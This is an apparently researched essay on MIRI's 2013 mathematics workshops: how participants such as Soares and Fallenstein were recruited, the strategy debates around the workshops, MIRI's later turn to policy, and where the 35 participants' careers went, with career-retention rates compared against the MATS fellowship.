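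Much of this work was also arguably irrelevant to Friendly AI. People who verify real software seldom run into the limits that Gödel and Löb discovered, and it is fairly easy to prove new theorems about kinds of agent that nobody else studies. In 2016 a MIRI researcher partly answered this objection by telling Open Philanthropy that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be built on logic, but that any general AI would have to deal with uncertainty when it could work out only a few of the consequences of what it knew. This is a better defence of the work on logical uncertainty, which any reasoner with limited time faces, than of the work on the Löbian obstacle, which arises for agents that insist on proof.

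MIRI found that it could describe many of its problems without mentioning AI, and that academics had already worked on every problem Yudkowsky had posed. University mathematicians could in principle have worked on them out of curiosity, but MIRI thought that people who were not thinking about Friendly AI could spend all day on something very close to what it needed and still produce nothing it could use. This gave it a reason to employ its own researchers.

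## From workshop participant to employee: the hires of 2014 and after

In the second half of 2013, 227 people applied to MIRI's workshops, and 23 of them attended one by the end of the year. This count excludes spam and people who clearly could not do mathematical research, such as, in MIRI's example, someone who would love to come to America to learn algebra.

The competition for workshop places was probably less open than the figure of one successful applicant in ten suggests. Between July and December, 23 people came to a research workshop for the first time. If these were the 23 successful applicants, then every newcomer had applied, including Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, whom the Institute had invited to a workshop in 2010, and John Baez, an established professor. More likely, MIRI sought some of them out and then counted them as applicants. The two numbers could match by coincidence,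 since some of the April participants may have applied to come back, but MIRI already knew roughly half of the 23 newcomers.

The applications also can't have brought in both of the people MIRI expected to hire from that year's workshops. Benya Fallenstein attended the April workshop, two months before applications opened, and Nate Soares first came in December.

### Soares and the course list

In March 2013 MIRI published a list of recommended courses for people who wanted to do its kind of mathematics. The list also covered functional programming, quantum computing and machine learning. Readers of its replacement, the *MIRI Research Guide*, noticed that it left these subjects out. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the original list in 2013, and it drew more visitors than MIRI's donation page.

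Soares was a software engineer at Google in Seattle, with degrees in computer science and economics. In *On saving the world*, he describes deciding at fourteen to redesign human government and working on the problem in private for most of a decade. While building a website to teach people to think more clearly, he kept finding essays on LessWrong that made his points better than he did. They persuaded him that he had overlooked the danger from AI. He distrusted this change of mind and spent months checking it, but by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

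He then started donating to MIRI and studying from its list. Soares (2014), in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, reported that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December. He had a full-time job, and on a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. He read from seven textbooks and finished five. He also posted reviews of the books and summaries of two MIRI papers on LessWrong, where MIRI's staff could follow his progress. He was under enough strain that he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

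MIRI invited him for the first two days of the December workshop and told him he could stay longer if things went well. He had been afraid of making a fool of himself. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein find one of that week's results on agents that trust their successors. In early January MIRI made him an unpaid research associate, and he kept his job. He told a reader that he wasn't yet confident he could do more good through research than through donations. On 1 April 2014 he became a full-time researcher at MIRI.

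The workshop was the last of many tests for Soares, most of which he had set himself. The visiting fellows had got into the house with little more than a CV, but MIRI could read four months of Soares's work before offering him two days at the workshop. Choosing someone this way took much less effort from MIRI, though the applicant had to do most of the work. Soares is also only one case. He had been two years ahead of his class in mathematics and had won regional competitions, and nobody counted the people who worked through the same books and never got an invitation.

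In his first year Soares wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers. He said in *Introductions* (Soares, 2015) that he was the main author of half of them, but a comment he had left under his earlier post put the number at nine. He also compiled the guide that replaced the course list. On 1 June 2015, less than eighteen months after his first workshop, he succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, welcomed the appointment on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with risks from AI.

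### Fallenstein and the start of a team

Fallenstein joined MIRI more gradually. She had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Vienna and a research job at Bristol University, where she worked on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour. According to MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), she studied Friendly AI in her spare time. She attended four of the five workshops of 2013, so Yudkowsky had worked with her for about a month, and much of the year's progress on self-trust was hers. When MIRI (2014) announced that she was joining, it could name specific results she had produced.

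Neither of the two had a doctorate, although 15 of the 35 people who attended in 2013 did. MIRI had just concluded that it needed more experienced participants. It may have found people with doctorates harder to hire, since they had academic careers to give up, but it did not say whether it had offered any of them a job.

Muehlhauser announced the hires in March 2014 at a party in Berkeley. In *One medical expansion of MIRI*, Muehlhauser (2014) invited longtime followers to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Ten years earlier, Tyler Emerson had announced that two members of such a team were confirmed. Both new researchers missed the party because Fallenstein was still in Britain and Soares was in Seattle. MIRI also took on two people part-time, Robby Bensinger to explain its open problems and Katja Grace to work on forecasting.

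### One participant in five

At least five more participants joined the staff later. The affiliations in MIRI's workshop lists give rough dates for most of them, and its announcements give exact dates for some. Soares mentioned in June 2015 that Jessica Taylor would start in August. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported that Abram Demski had accepted a post once he finished his doctorate, and MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Marcello Herreshoff from Google.

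| Name | First research workshop | Joined MIRI | Left MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | 2014 | On the staff list in May 2026 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 | President in May 2026 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | By May 2015 | Between April 2017 and May 2026 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | August 2015 | Between April and November 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | By August 2016 | Between November 2016 and November 2017 |
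| Abram Demski | July 2013 | Late 2016 or 2017 | Mid-2024 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012 | March 2017 | By May 2026 |

The seven workshops had 35 participants, including Yudkowsky, who already worked for MIRI. MIRI hired at least 7 of the other 34, or about 21%. That is a high rate for meetings that lasted about a week, and at the end of 2013 MIRI had expected only two hires. Some hires took years, though, as Taylor joined more than two years after her first workshop and Herreshoff more than four.

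MIRI hired a much larger share of the early arrivals than of the late ones. Of the 11 people who joined Yudkowsky in April 2013, it eventually hired five. Of the 23 who first came later that year, it hired two, Demski and Soares, and none of the 14 newcomers from September and November. MIRI presumably invited its best prospects first, and it had known several of them for years. It already had some connection to the two later hires as well, since Soares was a donor and Demski had written the paper that the July group came to discuss. MIRI may never have hired anyone it first heard of through an application in 2013.

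MIRI kept using workshops to look for researchers, mostly in a shorter form. Between May and August 2015 it held six three-day introductory workshops. Five people from outside MIRI attended the first, and two of them, Scott Garrabrant (the main author of *Logical Induction*) and Sam Eisenstat, later joined the staff. Three days were apparently enough for a first meeting, since MIRI could invite people back.

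In a public question session in June 2015, Soares called MIRI "talent-constrained", meaning that it was short of researchers rather than money. The research team had three members, probably Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and LaVictoire. Soares expected money to become the limit again once he had hired a handful more. He named four generous donors, including the former visiting fellow Mike Blume, and said that ten like them would give as much each year as Peter Thiel's foundation.

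### Mathematics or strategy

MIRI could have recruited people by inviting them to work on AI strategy. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) later published, Muehlhauser explained why it had chosen mathematics instead. Holden Karnofsky had called the meeting and brought Jacob Steinhardt, who had attended the April workshop, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

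Muehlhauser thought technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did, and that academics took them more seriously. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about strategy too, and saw mathematics as a way to reach them. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the strategic problem, and some workshop participants were going to join it. He also expected technical work to answer strategic questions that nobody could settle by armchair reasoning, such as how many of the AIs that narrowly miss being Friendly would be worse than an AI that didn't care about people.

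Yudkowsky had the simpler aim of finding people who would do the research, rather than people who would influence others. He had never had much hope of making a future AI project safe by handing it a set of results, because a safe project would have to be careful from the start.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He thought Muehlhauser oversimplified in talking about attracting the most intelligent people, since people are good at different things. He also denied that most AI researchers saw self-reference as an important problem, and he was less sure than MIRI that safety had to be built in from the beginning. If he was right about the last point, MIRI needed people who understood the systems others were building, and a workshop on Löb's theorem was unlikely to find them.

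Wei Dai had made a more fundamental objection on LessWrong a little earlier, a few days before a visit to Berkeley. He thought that making Friendly AI research popular might do more harm than good. The research was closely tied to the problem of building any general AI, so people who came for the mathematics might drift into making AI more powerful. They would publish interesting papers, which would attract others who cared only about the technical problems. Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the whole attempt was too dangerous.

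He saw no such danger in getting more people to think about strategy, and very few talented people were doing it. MIRI could hold workshops on the subject or join in when others wrote about it. He was dismayed to hear that Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman had worked out many strategic arguments years before and never written them down.

Muehlhauser replied that MIRI already did a lot of strategy work. It had paid Shulman for years to work mostly on strategy, and most of its publications were about it. But he thought new insights had come to require a lot of work. Bostrom's book had taken years, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure it contained anything new to insiders. He also argued that if someone was going to build a powerful AI anyway, it was better that more work had gone into its safety. Dai was not convinced. He thought an AI with almost the right goals might cause terrible suffering, while one with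 unrelated goals might merely replace humanity. Muehlhauser agreed that this deserved more analysis. When Dai asked what the workshops had taught MIRI about strategy so far, Muehlhauser admitted they had taught it very little.

Neither Muehlhauser nor Dai could test his view of recruitment, since MIRI never ran a series of strategy workshops to compare with the mathematical ones. Soares's career fits part of Muehlhauser's argument, because MIRI hired him to prove theorems and he became one of the best-known advocates of stopping the race to build more powerful AI. But the way he came to MIRI is closer to what Dai recommended. Soares was first drawn in by essays about reasoning and AI risk, not by mathematics. He accepted their conclusion, and then learned the mathematics because MIRI said it needed some.

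In June 2015, Dai asked Soares how he could tell whether MIRI's work was useful, irrelevant or harmful. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably make powerful AI arrive sooner. He accepted this because he expected disaster by default, so most of the harm would be that the disaster came sooner, while the theory might make it possible to avoid it. He would rather have ten years and systems built on solid theory than twenty years, with nineteen spent on makeshift methods and the last on patching them.

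Today's leading AI systems came from training ever larger neural networks, with little help from any theory of logical uncertainty, including MIRI's. Dai had raised that possibility in the same question, as one way MIRI's work could prove irrelevant. So far it looks like a better prediction than his fear that the work would speed up AI. But the drift he worried about could also happen through people changing jobs, which a list of published theorems would not show.

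### The end of the mathematics team

When someone in the same session asked Soares which neglected task most needed doing, he named policy work and international coordination. MIRI did not act on this for almost a decade. In 2016 it divided its research between its older mathematical programme and a new one on machine learning, led by Taylor. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on another approach that needed more engineering. It scaled back its research plans when it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 (MIRI 2024). It still spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, more than ten times the Institute's entire budget in 2011.

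In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its main work and closed the team that had continued the mathematics of the workshops. That August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Arguing about the decision, and later looking for money and work, had taken up much of his research time that year. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had drafted an open letter against closing the team, but changed their mind after talking to its members and deciding that the researchers would do better in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work.

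One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do policy and outreach. MIRI mostly hired other people for this work. In May 2026, its *Team* page listed 21 people below the leadership. About ten worked in communications, writing or media, and four researched the technical side of AI governance. Of the seven workshop participants MIRI had hired, only Soares and Fallenstein were still listed, Fallenstein under research. Such lists can be out of date, however. An older version of the page, *Our Team*, still included Demski among the full-time researchers in December 2024, months after he had left.

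MIRI (2025) said that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022 and that it was now raising the alarm. Its largest project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares. By March 2026 its stated aim was to halt the development of increasingly general AI, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its research page. This turn to outreach reversed its 2013 decision to leave most of that work to others.

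Public donations did not fully cover the new work. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, held in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million and brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. But the book reached politicians. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a congressman had held it up in the chamber that January.

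In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign about the risk of human extinction, with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) was glad MIRI was spending money on this but doubted the video would persuade anyone new, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence might kill people.

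## Where the 35 workshop participants went

MIRI listed 35 different people, including Yudkowsky, as participants in its seven research workshops. Everyone who came in November 2012 or May 2014 also attended in 2013, so MIRI's published statistics on its 2013 participants cover the whole group. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were women, and three held university posts as assistant professors or above. Nearly all were under 30.

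When they attended their first workshop, 26 of the 35 participants were at a university or research institute, five worked at Google, three were independent, and Yudkowsky was at MIRI. Another seven people, including the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, came only for the first day of a workshop and are not included in the counts below.

### From 2013 to 2026

The table tracks the 35 participants using MIRI's later workshop lists, which run to 2018, and the participants' own and their employers' pages. A dash means that the person does not appear on MIRI's lists after May 2014. That person may still have worked on alignment, since people can do so for years without going to a MIRI workshop.

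| Name | First workshop | Position then | Main work since, and where last traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihály Bárász | Nov 2012 | Google | – |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2012 | UC Berkeley | Led alignment research at OpenAI; head of the Alignment Research Center in November 2026 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Nov 2012 | Google | Joined MIRI in 2017; gone by May 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Nov 2012 | MIRI | Research, then public warnings about AI; still at MIRI in 2026 |
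| Stuart Armstrong | Apr 2013 | Oxford | – |
| Andrew Critch | Apr 2013 | UC Berkeley | Research at MIRI; back at UC Berkeley in November 2017 |
| Daniel Dewey | Apr 2013 | Oxford | – |
| Benya Fallenstein | Apr 2013 | Bristol | Research at MIRI; on its staff list in May 2026 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Apr 2013 | Wisconsin | Research at MIRI; there in April 2017 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Apr 2013 | Stanford | – |
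| Jessica Taylor | Apr 2013 | Stanford | Led MIRI's machine learning research; independent in November 2017 |
| Qiaochu Yuan | Apr 2013 | UC Berkeley | – |
| Abram Demski | Jul 2013 | Southern California | Research at MIRI until 2024; working on trust between agents in 2025 |
| Jonathan Lee | Jul 2013 | Cambridge | Cambridge in August 2015 |
| Will Sawin | Jul 2013 | Princeton | – |
| Wei Dai | Sep 2013 | Independent | Independent in November 2017 |
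| Gary Drescher | Sep 2013 | Independent | – |
| Kenny Easwaran | Sep 2013 | Southern California | – |
| Cameron Freer | Sep 2013 | MIT | Gamalon and Borelian in December 2016 |
| Ilya Shpitser | Sep 2013 | Southampton | – |
| Vladimir Slepnev | Sep 2013 | Google | – |
| Nisan Stiennon | Sep 2013 | Stanford | Google, then OpenAI, which he had left by January 2026 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Sep 2013 | MIT and Stanford | Stanford in November 2017 |
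| Catrin Campbell-Moore | Nov 2013 | LMU Munich | – |
| Jacob Hilton | Nov 2013 | Oxford | Research at OpenAI; now at the Alignment Research Center |
| Ramana Kumar | Nov 2013 | Cambridge | Paper with Fallenstein in 2015; Cambridge in April 2016 |
| Jan Leike | Nov 2013 | Freiburg | Alignment research at DeepMind and OpenAI; now at Anthropic |
| Bas Steunebrink | Nov 2013 | IDSIA, Switzerland | – |
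| Gregory Wheeler | Nov 2013 | LMU Munich | – |
| Nate Ackerman | Dec 2013 | Harvard | – |
| John Baez | Dec 2013 | UC Riverside | – |
| Jeremy Hahn | Dec 2013 | Harvard | – |
| Wojtek Moczydlowski | Dec 2013 | Google | – |
| Michele Reilly | Dec 2013 | Independent | Turing Inc. in August 2015 |
| Nate Soares | Dec 2013 | Google | Researcher at MIRI, then its head; president in May 2026 |

Of the 34 participants other than Yudkowsky, 17 came to another MIRI workshop between 2015 and 2017. Five of them were on MIRI's staff by then. The other 12 included Leike and Hilton, who each attended one of the three-day introductory workshops of 2015, and Stuhlmüller and Dai, who came to a 2017 meeting about how MIRI's research related to Christiano's.

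Most of the mathematicians and philosophers did not reappear, including Sawin, Hahn, Baez, Easwaran and Campbell-Moore. A professor like Baez was never very likely to change jobs after a week in Berkeley, and MIRI had other reasons for inviting him.

### Christiano, Leike and Hilton

At least three participants built careers in alignment without joining MIRI's staff. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, Christiano led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. He also did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer.

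He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later worked on AI safety for the American government. ARC is developing ways to analyse neural networks from the inside, according to Christiano's page. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November for *Paul Christiano* (2026), he had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and was still advising the government, though not on matters involving OpenAI. Christiano thought that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

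Leike was at Freiburg when he attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. He then took a doctorate in Australia under Marcus Hutter, who devised the ideal agent AIXI. According to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, he spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind to work on AI safety. MATS's *Jan Leike* credits him with an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind, and with work on the alignment of GPT-4 at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and co-leads its Alignment Science team.

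Hilton's first workshop was also the one in Oxford. He took a doctorate in set theory at Leeds and later worked at OpenAI, where his work also included learning from human feedback. ARC now lists him among its five full-time researchers. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* calls him ARC's executive director, but ARC and Christiano both give that title to Christiano. The profile may date from Christiano's time in government.

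All three therefore worked on the same method, which has almost nothing to do with Löb's theorem. Developers can use it without proving anything about the system they are training. MIRI had brought these people together to discuss mathematical logic, but their best-known later work was in machine learning.

Two of the Oxford workshop's six newcomers, Leike and Hilton, went on to long careers in alignment outside MIRI. MIRI hired none of the six, so the workshop looks like a failure if only MIRI's own recruits are counted.

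### Three ways of counting

The number of participants who stayed in alignment depends heavily on how the field is defined. Here, "alignment" includes research on the problem at a company, charity or university, and other work at an organisation that exists mainly to reduce the danger from AI. All staff posts count as full-time, and percentages are of all 35 participants.

| Definition | Narrow count | Main count | Wide count |
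|---|---|---|---|
| Ever held a full-time alignment post after attending | 10 (29%) | 11 (31%) | 14 (40%) |
| In alignment at the end of 2016 | 6 (17%) | 8 (23%) | 12 (34%) |
| In alignment in late 2026 | 4 (11%) | 6 (17%) | 7 (20%) |

The 11 people in the first row are Yudkowsky, the seven participants MIRI hired, Christiano, Leike and Hilton. The narrow count leaves out Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for over a decade before the first workshop.

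The wide count adds Armstrong, Dewey and Stiennon. Armstrong and Dewey were at Oxford when they first attended, in April 2013, and were still there that November. They count only if their jobs there were in alignment and if keeping an existing job is enough. Whether Stiennon counts depends on what he did at OpenAI. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (Stiennon, 2026) has a biographical note above it that calls him a former member of the technical staff, a title OpenAI gives both to people who make models more capable and to people who make them safer.

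At the end of 2016, six participants worked for MIRI: Critch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares, Taylor and Yudkowsky. The main count also includes Christiano and Demski, who were doing alignment research at universities. Christiano was about to start at OpenAI, and Demski had already accepted a job at MIRI. Counting only people in paid alignment posts would exclude both, although they started such posts within a few months.

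The wide count for 2016 also includes Leike, who was between his doctorate and his job at DeepMind, and Herreshoff, Stiennon and Freer, who came to MIRI's workshops that autumn and winter while working elsewhere. The case for counting Herreshoff is stronger than for the other two, because he came to three workshops in three months and joined the staff the following March. Hilton is not in any of the 2016 counts. *Jacob Hilton*, an online profile, dates his doctorate to 2016 and lists an undated job at the trading firm Jane Street.

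The six people in the main count for 2026 are Christiano, Fallenstein, Hilton, Leike, Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares and Yudkowsky qualify under the broad definition because they now spend much of their time trying to stop the development of more powerful AI. In November, Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely also has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation. This is work on AI risk but not alignment research, so the narrow count excludes both men. The wide count adds Demski, who was still working on trust between agents in 2025 but had no funding for that project.

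All these figures are minimums, and the ones for 2026 may be much too low. Seventeen people have a dash in the table, and the information on several others, including Critch, Taylor and Dai, ends in 2017. Any of them could be working on alignment today. Each one who is would add about three percentage points to the main figure, so ten would raise it from 17% to 46%. The figure in the first row depends less on recent job changes, but it would also rise if anyone with a dash had held an alignment post.

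### Who was already working on the problem

These rates don't measure what the workshops achieved, because MIRI often invited people who were already doing the work. At least 12 of the 35 had worked on one of the workshops' problems, or a very similar one, before they first attended.

Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and Armstrong had been developing decision theory or ideas about self-improving AI for years. Dewey had published a paper on how an AI could learn what people value. Demski, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Christiano each already had their own approach to one of the problems. Steunebrink had worked on programs that improve themselves, though not necessarily because he was worried about Friendly AI.

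The other 23 count as newcomers, though some already knew MIRI well, including Bárász, a donor. MIRI opened each of its 2013 workshops with a day or two of tutorials, and estimated that these introduced about 35 participants and first-day visitors to problems they didn't know well. This is consistent with the figure of 12, since someone who had spent years on decision theory might know very little about Löb's theorem.

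| Definition (main count) | Earlier work on the problems (12 people) | Newcomers (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ever held a full-time alignment post after attending | 6 (50%) | 5 (22%) |
| In alignment at the end of 2016 | 5 (42%) | 3 (13%) |
| In alignment in late 2026 | 3 (25%) | 3 (13%) |

The five newcomers who later had full-time posts are Critch, Taylor, Soares, Leike and Hilton. Soares is a borderline case because he had done no research on these problems before his workshop but had decided to help MIRI and spent four months studying for it. Counting him among the people with earlier work changes the first row to 7 of 13 (54%) against 4 of 22 (18%). Leaving out Yudkowsky instead gives 5 of 11 (45%) against 22%. In each version, people with earlier work were much more likely to have later had full-time posts.

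The combined rate can be misleading. Suppose that workshops have no effect on anyone's career, and that half of the people with earlier work and a fifth of newcomers will get alignment jobs anyway. If 12 participants had earlier work and 23 were newcomers, we would expect about 11 to end up in alignment jobs, which is the number in the main count. If all 35 were newcomers, we would expect seven. An organiser could therefore raise the apparent success rate from 20% to about 30% just by inviting more people with earlier work.

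This shows only that the total of 11 would be the same if the workshops had had no effect, not that they had none. They may also have helped people who would have stayed in the field anyway, for example by giving Christiano three colleagues to look for flaws in his first theorem.

Newcomers are a selected group too. Someone who spends a week discussing self-trusting AI agents is probably more interested in the subject than most mathematicians, and MIRI chose the most promising candidates. To measure its influence, MIRI would need to know what similar people did without attending a workshop.

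Of the 60 applicants MIRI judged promising in 2013, 37 did not attend a workshop that year. MIRI could have followed these 37 and compared them with those who attended. The comparison would not have been entirely fair, because MIRI presumably took the strongest candidates first and may have invited some of the others later. It could have avoided the first problem by choosing at random among candidates it rated about equally.

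Even if a lottery had decided who attended, the groups would have been too small to settle much. If four of the 37 (11%) and five of the 23 newcomers (22%) had gone on to alignment jobs, the workshops would appear to have doubled people's chances, but a gap of that size often arises by luck in groups this small.

### What participants said

When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were that they had come, the median rating was 8.5 out of 10, on a scale starting at 0. This is a good result for the organisers, but people can enjoy a week of mathematics without changing their plans.

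Soares has given the clearest account of changing course. Essays on LessWrong had persuaded him of MIRI's view five months before he attended the workshop, so the workshop probably changed what MIRI thought of him more than it changed his views on AI.

It is harder to tell how much MIRI's workshops influenced Hilton. He posted on LessWrong in April 2017 about algorithmic probability, a subject close to Demski's scheme. His next post there, in January 2022, was about training language models to be truthful as practice for aligning more powerful systems. That July he published a deep learning curriculum for people who wanted to work on aligning language models, much as MIRI had once published a reading list for mathematicians. He had attended his first workshop more than eight years before the 2022 posts. It may have given him an interest that he could act on once there were suitable jobs,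 or he may have attended because he was already interested. The short professional biographies of Hilton, Leike and Christiano don't mention the workshops, though such biographies leave out most of what people did in their twenties.

### Comparison with MATS

MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, is the best-known of the later programmes with similar aims. It matches people with experienced researchers for about three months. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertised a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. It counted 446 past fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. An email announcement from MATS made the same claim only about alumni who finished before 2025.

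Eighty percent is far above any of the workshop figures, but MATS has published several rates with different definitions.

| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop participants | In alignment about three years later, at the end of 2016 | At least 23% |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey | Working or interning in alignment, or researching it independently | 78% |
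| MATS fellows who stayed for an extension in spring 2024 | Working full-time on AI safety within five months | 61% |

The lower figure comes from the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which used a stricter question. Including the another 22% of extension fellows who were doing some safety-related work brings the total to 83%. A third of the group were pursuing independent research, which can mean anything from a funded project to an unpaid job search. The extension fellows were also a selected group, since they had already finished the main programme and continued their research.

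People who left the field also have less reason to answer a survey. In the survey behind the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 46% of alumni responded and 78% of those were in alignment, so only 36% of all alumni were confirmed to be in alignment. The real share was almost certainly much higher, but the minimums for the workshops likewise count anyone without a later record as having left. Counting MATS alumni the same way makes the gap between the programmes much smaller, with 36% for MATS and 23% to 34% for the workshops at the end of 2016.

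A more recent survey shows how unreliable such numbers are. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and later analysed the answers of 106 people from its fourth to eighth cohorts. The rates for each cohort imply that 101 of them, or 95%, worked at an AI safety organisation, although the summary on the same page gives a range of 50% to "80%+". The rates also imply that 86 of the 106 worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. The two groups must overlap heavily, and the analysts may have miscoded some answers. The analysts warn that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treat its results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

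The job market had also changed. At the end of 2013, MIRI was planning to hire two people, which would have been 6% of the 34 participants other than Yudkowsky if all of them had wanted to work there. Places like Oxford had a few more jobs, but OpenAI did not exist until December 2015 and Anthropic until 2021. The number in the first row of the workshop counts rose as these jobs appeared. Leike and Hilton are in that row because companies that barely existed, or did not exist, when they met in Oxford later wanted people to work on alignment.

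MATS fellows had many more places to work. Their mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and several independent research groups. A mentor could see a fellow's work for three months and recommend hiring them. Alumni in the 2025 survey most often said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions). They also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). These last three help most when there are several possible employers.

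MATS fellows had also generally applied because they wanted to do this kind of work. MIRI was partly looking for people to spend a week trying to solve a particular problem, and it would have been pleased with a theorem from a mathematician who then went back to number theory.

MATS has at least asked some of its fellows what they would have done otherwise. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, of the 63 fellows that winter, 24% might have researched alignment independently without a mentor and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment, though they could choose more than one answer. The first group would have been in alignment anyway, at least for that winter, so MATS can take credit for improving their work but not for bringing them into the field. There is some evidence of such improvement in the 2024 alumni survey, where 10% thought that MATS had brought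 forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks that without programmes like it, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that one of them answered their emails. He added that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very proficient. If he is right, some of the rejected applicants probably entered the field anyway, and comparing their careers with those of participants would be a much better way to measure the programme's effect than surveying participants alone.

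About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship, some 600 reached the last stage, and MATS offered places to about 120. This is roughly 5% of applicants, half the rate at which MIRI's applicants got into a workshop in 2013. Selection this strict could produce a high retention rate even if the fellowship taught people nothing. MATS could follow the around 480 rejected finalists, 13 times as many as MIRI's 37, to find out how much difference a place makes.
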